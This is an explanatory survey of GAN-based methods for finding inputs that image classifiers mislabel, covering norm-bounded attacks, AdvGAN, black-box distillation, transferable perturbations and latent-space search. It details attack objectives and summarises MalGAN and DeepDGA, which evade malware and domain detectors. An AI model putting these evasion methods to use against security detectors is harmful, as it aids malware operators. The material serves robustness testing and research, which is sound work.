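# Using generative adversarial networks to find inputs that a classifier gets wrong

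## What these methods are for and the ideas they rest on

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Developers usually judge it by running it on a test set, a batch of pictures held back from training, and counting the correct labels. They can also search for its errors. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learn to produce realistic images, can make new pictures or alter existing ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Researchers have built such methods since 2017, partly to attack classifiers and partly to find out what confuses them.

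Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, trained a classifier to sort faces into female and male. They used CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the classifier reached 99.7% accuracy on a test set made up of a tenth of the collection. That leaves about 60 errors in some 20,000 photographs. A tester can look through those errors, but they all come from pictures much like the training pictures. They don't show whether the classifier would still label a particular woman correctly if she put on glasses, had paler skin or were twenty years older. Photographing more people would help, but slowly, whereas a generator can add glasses to a face that is already in the test set.

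### Adversarial examples and norm bounds

The search for such errors grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong although people label them correctly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a deep network misclassify a photograph by changing it almost imperceptibly. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures.

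The classifier under test is called the target classifier, written $f$. A tester with white-box access has its parameters and can therefore compute its gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel value raises or lowers the output. A tester with black-box access sees only the outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a targeted attack as one that aims for a particular wrong label. A non-targeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the two are the same when there are only two labels.

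To quantify "hardly perceptible", researchers usually use a norm, which measures the size of the change $\delta$ between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three in common use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed. $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value. A norm bound is a cap, $\varepsilon$, on one of these. Under an $L_\infty$ bound of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 may change to anything between 112 and 128, and every pixel may change by that much at once.

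Three methods for finding errors by small pixel changes recur as baselines. All of them need white-box access.

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the training loss $L$, a number that rises as the classifier gives the correct label $y$ less probability, and moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss ($\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters):

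$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each one it pulls the result back into the allowed region, so that in the formula $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ replaces any point outside the region with the nearest point inside:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

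In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start projected gradient descent from many random points in the region of allowed changes to an input. They conjecture that no other method relying on gradients alone will do much better.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, where the other two spend a fixed budget. In its $L_2$ form it minimises

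$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z$ holds the classifier's raw scores for each label, $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term stops falling once $t$ leads every other label by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ asks for a more confident mistake.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explain that changes this small can affect a classifier because their effects add up. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each value by a weight of average size 0.01 and sums the results. If every value moves by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by 12,288 × 0.03 × 0.01, or about 3.7. The effect comes from the whole image at once, which is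 also why a person can make little sense of the noise.

Norms are a convenient but poor measure of how different two images look to people. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would notice, yet for most images the shift is a large change under any of these norms, because dark pixels replace light ones along sharp edges. Images at the same $L_2$ distance from an original can also range from nearly identical to obviously spoiled. Adding glasses to a face breaks a tight $L_\infty$ bound, because the frames turn skin-coloured pixels black, but viewers can still tell whose face it is.

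### GANs, latent vectors and conditional generators

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN in 2014. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training data and not from $G$. The two networks train against each other on one objective:

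$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a high probability, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated images a low one. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the sum and adjusting $G$ to lower it. $G$ affects only the second term, and can lower it only by producing images that $D$ gives a higher probability of being real. For a generator whose images have distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator returns $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$. Ideally, training ends with $p_g$ equal to $p_{\text{data}}$ and $D$ returning one half for every image.

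Goodfellow and colleagues say that their proof of this end point does not apply to real networks, which have limited capacity. They also warn that $G$ can collapse, sending many different values of $z$ to the same image. That may be tolerable for someone who only wants attractive pictures, but it prevents a tester from exposing errors on any kind of face that the generator never produces. A method's coverage is how much of the variety of possible inputs it can reach. A GAN also provides no explicit formula for the probability of an image, so the tester cannot look up how typical a generated face is.

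"Adversarial" has two meanings, and the 2014 GAN paper already noted that they were sometimes confused. In a GAN, it refers to the contest between $G$ and $D$, with no outside classifier. An adversarial example is used to analyse a classifier, without training a generator. Methods that combine the two add the classifier $f$ as a third network and look for images that pass as real but that $f$ mislabels.

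The list $z$ is the latent vector, and all possible latent vectors form the latent space. This space has far fewer dimensions than the space of images. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) used 128 numbers to produce colour pictures with 12,288 pixel values. Nearby latent vectors tend to give similar pictures, so a small step in latent space might narrow a building or thicken a pen stroke, whereas a small step in pixel space usually just adds grain.

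A plain GAN gives no control over what it generates. The remedy proposed in the 2014 paper is to feed a condition $c$, such as a label, to both networks. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) uses a version with an extra classifier that learns to predict labels. Training pushes the generator towards images from which that classifier can recover the requested label. The tester can then request "female", vary $z$, and get many different faces that people should all label female.

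An attribute-conditioned generator takes an existing photograph $x$ of a face and a list $a$ of attribute values, and returns $G(x, a)$, the same face with those values. Joshi and colleagues represent each attribute with one number. For facial hair, zero or below might mean none and a positive value some. A good generator changes the named attribute and reproduces everything else. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate in practice, a problem known as entanglement. For example, asking for an older face may add grey hair or glasses as well as wrinkles.

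### The oracle and two sets of errors

Once a method can produce any face at all, the tester needs a definition of an error that does not refer to distance from a photograph. Song and colleagues supply one. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of all digital images and $\mathcal{O}$ the part of it that looks realistic to people. An oracle $o$ gives each image in $\mathcal{O}$ its true label, and in practice the oracle is human judgement. $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of test images, which also lies in $\mathcal{O}$. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

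$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}: \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\wedge\; f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

and the unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

In these two formulas, $x'$ is the original image and $x$ is the altered one. The first definition requires that $x$ be close to a test image $x'$, that $f$ classify $x'$ correctly, that both images have the same true label, and that $f$ misclassify $x$. The second requires only that $x$ be realistic and that $o(x) \neq f(x)$. Every image in $\mathcal{A}_p$ meets both of these conditions, so $\mathcal{A}_p$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$. The converse does not hold, since a face that $f$ mislabels after a generator adds glasses belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$ but may not be close to any test photograph. $\mathcal{A}_u$ also includes the 60 or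 so unaltered test photographs that the CelebA classifier got wrong.

The difficulty is computing $o$, because anyone who could write it as a program would deploy that program in place of $f$. Perturbation methods avoid the problem by using the original photograph's label, on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter it. A generated image has no original, and a search may try thousands of candidates, far too many for people to label. So the search relies on the label the generator was supposed to produce, and people check the finished images afterwards. Song and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the images. Five workers labelled each image, and the majority decided. They could also choose "N/A" for an image that was not legitimate or fitted no label, which in effect asked them whether it belonged to $\mathcal{O}$.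 For faces, the workers had only the picture to go on, so the "true" label records only how people read the face.

Some methods define success without the oracle. Zhao and colleagues, and Joshi and colleagues, look for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that changes the classifier's answer, so that $f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x)$. That change is an error only if $f$ classified $x$ correctly and the edit did not change the true label. If an edit turns a face that people call female into one that they call male, $f$ should change its answer, but the edit would still count as a success.

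### Why testers turned to generators

Zhao and colleagues objected to pixel noise because a deployed classifier is unlikely to be given it, and because it offers little insight into why the decision changed or how to prevent the mistake. The second objection matters more to the tester with the face classifier. A noise pattern shows that $f$ fails somewhere near one photograph, whereas a pair of faces that differ only in their glasses gives the tester something to check next, such as how many women in the training data wear glasses.

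Security research reached a similar conclusion by considering what attackers need. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that people can't distinguish from the original. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Spammers create their images from scratch. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or re-film a screen to avoid automatic detection, and their viewers tolerate the result. Song and colleagues add that an attacker could manufacture a stop sign with a different font or a smaller size to fool a classifier, and drivers would still recognise it.

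Norm bounds do have advantages, though. For small $\varepsilon$, the changed input keeps its label, so nobody has to check it. The set of permitted changes is exact, so two attacks can be compared fairly, and Mądry and colleagues can state precisely what it would mean for a classifier to withstand every attack in the set. Using a generator sacrifices most of these advantages in exchange for realism, meaning how hard it is for people to tell a generated input from a real one, and for failures that a person can describe. The available labels can also limit the search. An attribute-conditioned generator trained on CelebA can vary glasses and pale skin because annotators labeled every photograph for both. They did not label headscarves, so a search over those labels will not reveal an error that headscarves cause. The main question about these methods is how far a tester can have realism, coverage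 and a wide range of failures at once.

They developed in roughly this order:

- In 2017 Baluja and Fischer trained a network to output perturbations directly, and Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator to keep the results realistic, in a method called AdvGAN.
- Latent search began in October 2017 with the "natural adversarial examples" of Zhao and colleagues, and Song and colleagues extended it to class-conditional generators in 2018.
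- Attribute editing followed in 2019, when Joshi and colleagues adjusted the attribute values themselves and a method called SemanticAdv blended the generator's internal feature maps, the grids of numbers that represent an image between two layers.
- By 2023 testers could describe an attribute in words, using models that match images with text, and no longer had to rely on a dataset's own labels.
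- Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, also came into use for these attacks around 2023, a move that Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, put down to their better image quality and have since carried over to the laser-scan images that self-driving cars use.

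## Training a network to produce the perturbation

Projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack run a new search for each image, so perturbing 10,000 faces takes 10,000 searches, each with many passes through the classifier. Nothing learnt from one face is used on the next. A tester can instead train a second network that takes an image and returns the altered version in one pass. The training takes a lot of computation but happens only once per classifier.

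Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, did this with a network $g$ that minimises, summed over the training images,

$$\beta\, L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), f(x))$$

$L_X$ is the distance between the altered image and the original. $L_Y$ measures how far the classifier's new output is from a reordered copy of its old one, in which the attacker's chosen wrong label comes first and the other labels keep their order. The weight $\beta$ sets how much resemblance to the original counts. When Baluja and Fischer lowered $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.001 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the success rate of one of their networks rose from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the altered digits resembled the originals less.

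Security researchers had meanwhile used GANs against classifiers that don't process images. Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, generated internet domain names of the kind that malware uses to contact its operators. A detector caught 48% of these names, compared with at least 85% of the names from each of ten existing generators. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, built MalGAN, which adds irrelevant system calls to the list of calls that a malicious program makes but never removes any, since that might break the program. Detection fell from over 90% to about 2% or less for all six detectors they tried.

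### How AdvGAN works

With AdvGAN, Xiao and colleagues extended the use of a discriminator to images. The generator takes a photograph $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, a grid of changes the same size as the photograph. The sum $x + G(x)$ goes to two other networks. The discriminator $D$ is trained to distinguish it from real images of the same class, and the target classifier $f$, whose parameters stay fixed, outputs a score for each label. Gradients computed from both outputs are used to update the generator.

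The discriminator's part is the usual GAN objective, with the altered photograph in place of an image made from random numbers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)$$

The classifier supplies the loss that makes the attack an attack. For a wanted wrong label $t$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell_f(x + G(x), t)$$

where $\ell_f$ is low when $f$ answers $t$. Xiao and colleagues use the Carlini-Wagner score difference with $\kappa = 0$, so the pressure stops as soon as $t$ overtakes every other label. The remaining loss limits the size of the perturbation:

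$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

Perturbations smaller than $c$ cost nothing, and larger ones cost more the further they exceed it. The generator minimises the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

while the discriminator maximises it. In the experiments Xiao and colleagues also imposed a hard $L_\infty$ bound on the output: 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

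If the generator output zeros everywhere, the hinge loss would be zero and the discriminator could not tell $x + 0$ from a real photograph, because it is one. Only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ penalizes this solution, so the results depend heavily on the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Xiao and colleagues tried two simpler objectives on MNIST under the same bound of 0.3. With all three losses, the attack succeeded on 98.3% of digits. Without the discriminator, it succeeded on 91.1%. When they also replaced the hinge with a plain penalty on $\|G(x)\|_2$, which is close to what Baluja and Fischer used, the rate fell to 86.2%. This second drop makes sense, since the plain penalty applies to every change and the hinge only to changes beyond $c$. The seven-point drop from removing the discriminator is harder to explain, because the discriminator's loss rewards images that resemble their original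 class, which doesn't obviously help make $f$ assign a different one. Xiao and colleagues give no explanation, and the differences may partly reflect how well they tuned each version. The success rates measure only how often $f$ erred, not whether the discriminator made the digits look more realistic.

### Attacking a classifier through its outputs

Training the generator requires the gradients of $f$. With black-box access, the tester has only the outputs, and so trains a stand-in, $\hat f$, to imitate them. This is called distillation. The static version collects the target's outputs on a set of ordinary images and minimises

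$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{H}\big(\hat f(x), f(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is cross-entropy, a measure of how far two sets of label probabilities differ. The tester then trains AdvGAN against $\hat f$ and hopes that the resulting images also fool $f$. Mostly they don't. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues got success rates of 10.3% and 13.3% on two target networks.

The trouble is that $\hat f$ has learnt to agree with $f$ on ordinary photographs only. The generator looks for inputs on which $\hat f$ goes wrong, and these are unlike anything in the data that $\hat f$ learnt from, so its mistakes there may be its own. Dynamic distillation corrects this by alternating two steps:

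1. Hold $\hat f$ fixed and train the generator and discriminator against it.
2. Send the new images $x + G(x)$ to the real target, and train $\hat f$ to match its answers on them as well as on the ordinary images.

When the generator finds an input that fools only the stand-in, the next round of training on the target's answers corrects the stand-in. The success rates on CIFAR-10 rose to 78.5% and 81.8%. On MNIST the gain depended on the target network, with the rate rising from 30.7% to 93.4% on one but only from 87.3% to 94.0% on another. MalGAN had already used much the same loop, relabelling each batch of altered malware with the real detector before updating its substitute. The method needs a steady stream of queries, which an outside attacker might struggle to hide. Testers examining their own classifier don't have to hide queries, but they usually have its gradients too, so they have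 less need for a stand-in.

### Speed, and classifiers trained to resist

Once trained, the generator can perturb images without access to $f$. Xiao and colleagues call this semi-whitebox access. They report that generating 1,000 adversarial examples takes under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for a Carlini-Wagner-style optimisation attack. These figures exclude the time spent training the generator. For a tester who has a few hundred photographs and changes the classifier every week, a slow attack on each image may well take less time overall. Training a generator is worthwhile when someone needs millions of perturbed images, most obviously for adversarial training, a defence in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that the classifier learns to label them correctly.

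Xiao and colleagues also tried AdvGAN on classifiers that had already had such training. They made the images against an undefended network and then showed them to defended versions of it. Across fifteen combinations of network and defence, AdvGAN succeeded between 5.6% and 29.5% of the time, and it beat both rival attacks in fourteen of them. The rates against iterative training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, include the exception, which is MNIST network B:

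| Defended network | Fast gradient sign method | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, network B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, network C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

As the rows above show, the adversarial training in these experiments was not limited to the fast gradient sign method, so Wiyatno and colleagues were mistaken to criticize it on that ground. A better criticism is that the generator never trained against the defended networks, so the low success rates don't show that those networks would withstand a generator that had.

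The CIFAR-10 rates may also overstate the attacks' success, because adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary photographs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that a standard network labelled 91.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 74.4% for the same design after adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they excluded images that the defended network already got wrong. If they didn't, some of the 29.5% consists of ordinary errors, which would also explain why the crude single-step attack reaches 22.8%.

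AdvGAN did well in a public contest to attack a defended MNIST classifier from Mądry's group. With access to the model, it lowered accuracy to 88.93%, compared with about 93.7% for projected gradient descent.

### How much realism the discriminator adds

The main argument for AdvGAN is that its altered images look realistic. Xiao and colleagues took 100 photographs from a set resembling ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and altered each one to make Inception-v3, a well-known classifier, give a randomly chosen wrong label. All 100 attacks succeeded. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw each original beside its altered version for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered version in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would produce.

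The $L_\infty$ bound in that study was 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 2.6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and people may be unable to see a change of that size however it is made. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* showed 330 people photographs of birds, some of them perturbed, and asked which had been altered. The perturbations came from ordinary attacks with no GAN involved, so the test is close to a control. People did poorly at bounds of 1 and 2, but they spotted most of the altered images at 4 and over 80% at 8. The task differs from choosing the more realistic of two pictures, and these participants had seen examples of what to look for, so if anything they were more likely to notice a change.

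Other studies also got near-chance results without a discriminator. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), by much the same team as AdvGAN, describes an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. In the same two-second test, people chose its images as the more realistic 47.0% of the time. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) reports that the majority vote of eleven workers correctly sorted altered from unaltered faces 47% of the time at a bound of 12, and 64% at 16. Noise may be harder to see on faces than on birds, or the attack may use less of the change its bound allows, since the average change was under 5 at the bound of 12. Either way, a score near 50% at a bound of 2.6 is weak evidence that the discriminator helps.

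Its effect should show at looser bounds, which the human study did not test. The 98.3% success rate came from MNIST at a bound of 0.3, thirty times as loose as the bound in that study. When Song and colleagues ran plain projected gradient descent on digits at a bound of 0.31, people picked out the altered digit 92.9% of the time. AdvGAN's digits may look better than that. Xiao and colleagues describe them as somewhat highlighted versions of the originals. But the AdvGAN paper's high success rate and near-perfect realism score come from different experiments, so it would be wrong to quote them together as though one set of images had achieved both.

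Several researchers have since removed the discriminator or found no use for it. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) tried adding a discriminator's loss to their generator and got worse results. *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021) describes retraining a similar attack without a discriminator. The success rate rose from 0.96 to 0.98, and each pass through the training data took 15 minutes instead of 20, but results got worse quickly as the researchers allowed larger pixel changes.

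Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*, argue against using a discriminator. Fooling it guarantees only that another network can't separate the images, not that a person can't, and the guarantee is unnecessary if the perturbation is small enough. They also reran AdvGAN on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It had no effect on the accuracy of three of the five classifiers, which stayed at exactly 94.0%, 91.1% and 93.7%. The altered images were practically identical to the originals, so the generator had apparently settled on the all-zeros solution. On the other two classifiers, AdvGAN cut accuracy to 16.0% and 10.8%. Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned AdvGAN carefully, but the result suggests that the balance between the losses can be delicate.

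The best evidence for the discriminator comes from text, where no pixel bound limits the changes. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) describes a generator trained to write film reviews that a sentiment classifier mislabels. On one dataset, removing the discriminators raised the rate at which it fooled the classifier from 90.2% to 94.1%, but cut the share of valid reviews from 75% to 15%. On a second dataset, the valid share fell from 73% to 12%. Without discriminators, the generator could put a word like "bad" into a supposedly positive review, making the classifier's "negative" label correct.

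So a discriminator seems to matter when the generator can change what the input is, which a tight norm bound prevents. None of these image studies showed people the outputs of the same generator trained with and without a discriminator at the same loose bound. That comparison would settle how much of AdvGAN's realism comes from the discriminator.

### Perturbations that work on many images and many classifiers

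Most later work on such generators tried to make perturbations that work more widely rather than ones that look more realistic. Some of it is on universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to almost any image. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), a network turns a random vector into such a pattern. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that this produces a distribution of patterns, whereas earlier methods produced only one. *NAG* (2017) also does this with a GAN-like model. Poursaeed and colleagues scaled their generator's output to a fixed norm. At an $L_\infty$ bound of 10, a single pattern changed the answers of three ImageNet classifiers on 80% to 84% of images, compared with 78% to 79% for the earlier iterative method.

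The other line of work seeks transferable perturbations, which also fool classifiers that the generator never trained against. Baluja and Fischer's perturbations transferred poorly. One network that succeeded on 82.5% of digits against its own target succeeded on between 7.7% and 28.9% against four other classifiers, and the classifier that shared the target's architecture was no easier to fool than the rest. Training against three classifiers at once raised success on the two unseen ones to between 35% and 70%. *AdvGAN++* (2019) still aimed for a stronger attack on a chosen target rather than transferability. It reports higher success than AdvGAN from a generator that starts from the image's latent features instead of the image, and argues that those features are easier to disturb.

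*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) goes furthest, training generators on paintings, comics or medical scans and then using them to fool classifiers of ordinary photographs, with success rates up to about 99% at a bound of 10. The paper's "discriminator" is a frozen, pretrained classifier, and no network is trained to assess realism. The paper also tests random noise as a control, which many other papers don't. In the hardest setting, where the generator trained against a chest X-ray classifier, the generator trained on comics fooled one photograph classifier 48.5% of the time, compared with 23.6% for noise of the same size. The generator trained on X-rays fooled another classifier 22.0% of the time, compared with 18.1% for noise. Papers should report this baseline with any success rate at these bounds.

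*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains a generator to disturb the features of networks that learnt from unlabelled images, within an $L_\infty$ bound. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared over a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 images at a bound of 16 out of 255. The best generator, which pushes apart a classifier's feature maps for the original and the altered image, had an average success rate of 75% across thirteen undefended and defended models. The cross-domain generator came next with 70%, and GE-AdvGAN, a descendant of AdvGAN, scored 52%. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing these averages with those of other kinds of attack, since the methods can be combined.

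On the adversarially trained model in that benchmark, all seven generators scored between 38% and 46%, while the fast gradient sign method from 2014 scored 40%. Most attacks of other kinds also scored near 40%, which suggests that much of the figure is the model's ordinary error rate. The perturbation bound of 16 out of 255 is twice the one at which people spotted over 80% of the perturbed birds. The generators are strong attacks on undefended classifiers, but their perturbations may be visible.

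### What a tester can learn from the perturbations

The person testing the face classifier can use a trained generator to estimate how many test photographs a change of a given size can make the classifier get wrong. A high success rate proves that the errors exist, but a low one is only weak evidence that they are rare, because the generator may have failed to train, as AdvGAN apparently did on Imagenette. A few runs of projected gradient descent would show whether the generator failed or the classifier is hard to fool.

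The perturbations sometimes also have recognizable content. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained universal patterns to produce a chosen label, they came to resemble objects of that class. Baluja and Fischer found that a few orange specks on a dog's face were enough for an ImageNet classifier to label the image "volcano", and that darker, more irregular lines on a runway caused a space shuttle to be labeled a zebra. These examples suggest more about what the classifier relies on than most pixel noise does, but a person has to notice the resemblance and guess what it means.

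A generator may add nearly the same perturbation to every input. One of Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet generators added roughly the same faint piece of a football to every picture. Eight years later, *NAT* (2025) reports that generators of this kind still often produce one pattern whatever the input, and proposes training separate generators against individual neurons to get different patterns. Unless a tester has checked that the perturbations differ, a large set of misclassified images may show only one failure of the classifier.

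The bound also confines every output to the neighbourhood of a photograph that the tester already has. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps cannot put glasses on a face, so a generator could succeed on 98% of the test faces and the tester still would not know whether the classifier handles glasses correctly. Retraining on such images would not obviously help with glasses, either. DeepDGA generated domain names without having to stay close to an original. When Anderson and colleagues added 10,000 of these names to a detector's training data, its average detection rate for malware families absent from that data rose from 68% to 70%. The gain is small, but it is on inputs of a new kind, which a generator tied to existing photographs cannot supply.

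## Searching a generator's latent space for misclassified images

A tester can drop the bound on pixel changes by searching over latent vectors instead of pixel values. The tester trains an ordinary GAN, leaves the generator $G$ fixed, and looks for a vector $z$ whose image $G(z)$ the target classifier $f$ gets wrong. Because every candidate comes from the generator, even a large change usually leaves a plausible digit or face. The search can start from an existing photograph and find a nearby variation that changes the classifier's answer, or start from a random vector and produce a synthetic face.

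### Starting from a given image

Zhao and colleagues start from a picture $x$, so they first need a latent vector that reproduces it. This step is inversion. A GAN maps vectors to images but not images to vectors, so they train another network, the inverter, to go the other way. With the generator fixed, the inverter minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(\mathrm{Inv}(x)) - x\| \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|z - \mathrm{Inv}(G(z))\|$$

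For the first term, the inverter turns a real picture into a vector, the generator turns that vector back into a picture, and any difference between the two pictures is penalised. The second term starts from a random vector, which the generator turns into a picture and the inverter turns back into a vector, and penalises any difference between the two vectors. This keeps the inverter's output among the vectors that the generator learnt to handle. The training needs no labels.

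The "natural adversarial example" is then $G(z^*)$, where $z^*$ is the closest vector to $\mathrm{Inv}(x)$ that changes the classifier's answer:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\,\|\tilde z - \mathrm{Inv}(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

The simpler of two search algorithms works outwards in thin shells:

1. Compute $z' = \mathrm{Inv}(x)$ and set the radius $r$ to zero.
2. Draw $N$ random vectors whose distance from $z'$ is between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$, generate an image from each, and get its label from $f$.
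3. If every label equals $f(x)$, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, return the image with a changed label whose vector is closest to $z'$.

For images, Zhao and colleagues used $N = 5{,}000$ and $\Delta r = 0.01$. At those settings, a search that ends at a distance of 1.61 takes about 160 rounds and 800,000 queries.

The faster algorithm, hybrid shrinking search, starts from a large outer limit and works inwards. Whenever a sample changes the label, its distance becomes the new limit. When no sample does, the next batch comes only from the outer half of the remaining range, so it covers that half more densely. Once the range is narrower than $\Delta r$, the algorithm moves inwards one thin shell at a time, and it stops after a set number of shells in a row contain no sample that changes the label. It gave similar results about four times as fast. Both algorithms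 give only an upper bound on the smallest distance, because random samples can miss a closer vector that changes the label.

Neither algorithm uses gradients, so both also work on classifiers that have none, such as random forests, which are made of decision trees. Zhao and colleagues compared a random forest with LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits, on 100 MNIST images. They also compared three classifiers of sentence pairs on 1,260 test sentences. The last column of the table gives the share of inputs for which each classifier required the largest latent change among the classifiers tested on the same task.

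| Classifier | Test accuracy | Average latent distance | Needed the largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (digits) | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
| LeNet (digits) | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |
| Word embeddings (sentences) | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM (sentences) | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM (sentences) | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

The more accurate classifier needed a larger change in both tasks. Zhao and colleagues then trained 80 digit classifiers that differed in layer size, regularisation and amount of training data, and found a strong correlation between accuracy and average distance. They conclude that the distance can be used to rank classifiers without labelled test data. That seems reasonable for networks of similar design, but it isn't safe to assume in general. A classifier that gives every image the same label would look perfectly robust, because no latent change would alter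 its answer.

The correlation also suggests that many of the images found for good classifiers are not misclassified. The search stops when the label changes, and a perfect $f$ would change its label only once the image showed something else. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small latent change preserves the class, and that some generated images seemed to belong to a different one. In their experiment with photographs of churches and towers, one way the search changed the label from "church" to "tower" was by turning a tree into a tower, which makes "tower" a fair label.

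A small human study is consistent with this. For 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question, people judged that 88% of the images found for the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those found for LeNet. They thought the image found for the random forest was closer to the original 87% of the time. For digits classified by LeNet, they judged the latent changes more natural than those made by the fast gradient sign method in 78% of comparisons. None of the questions were about which digit an image showed, so the study does not measure whether the changes preserved the label.

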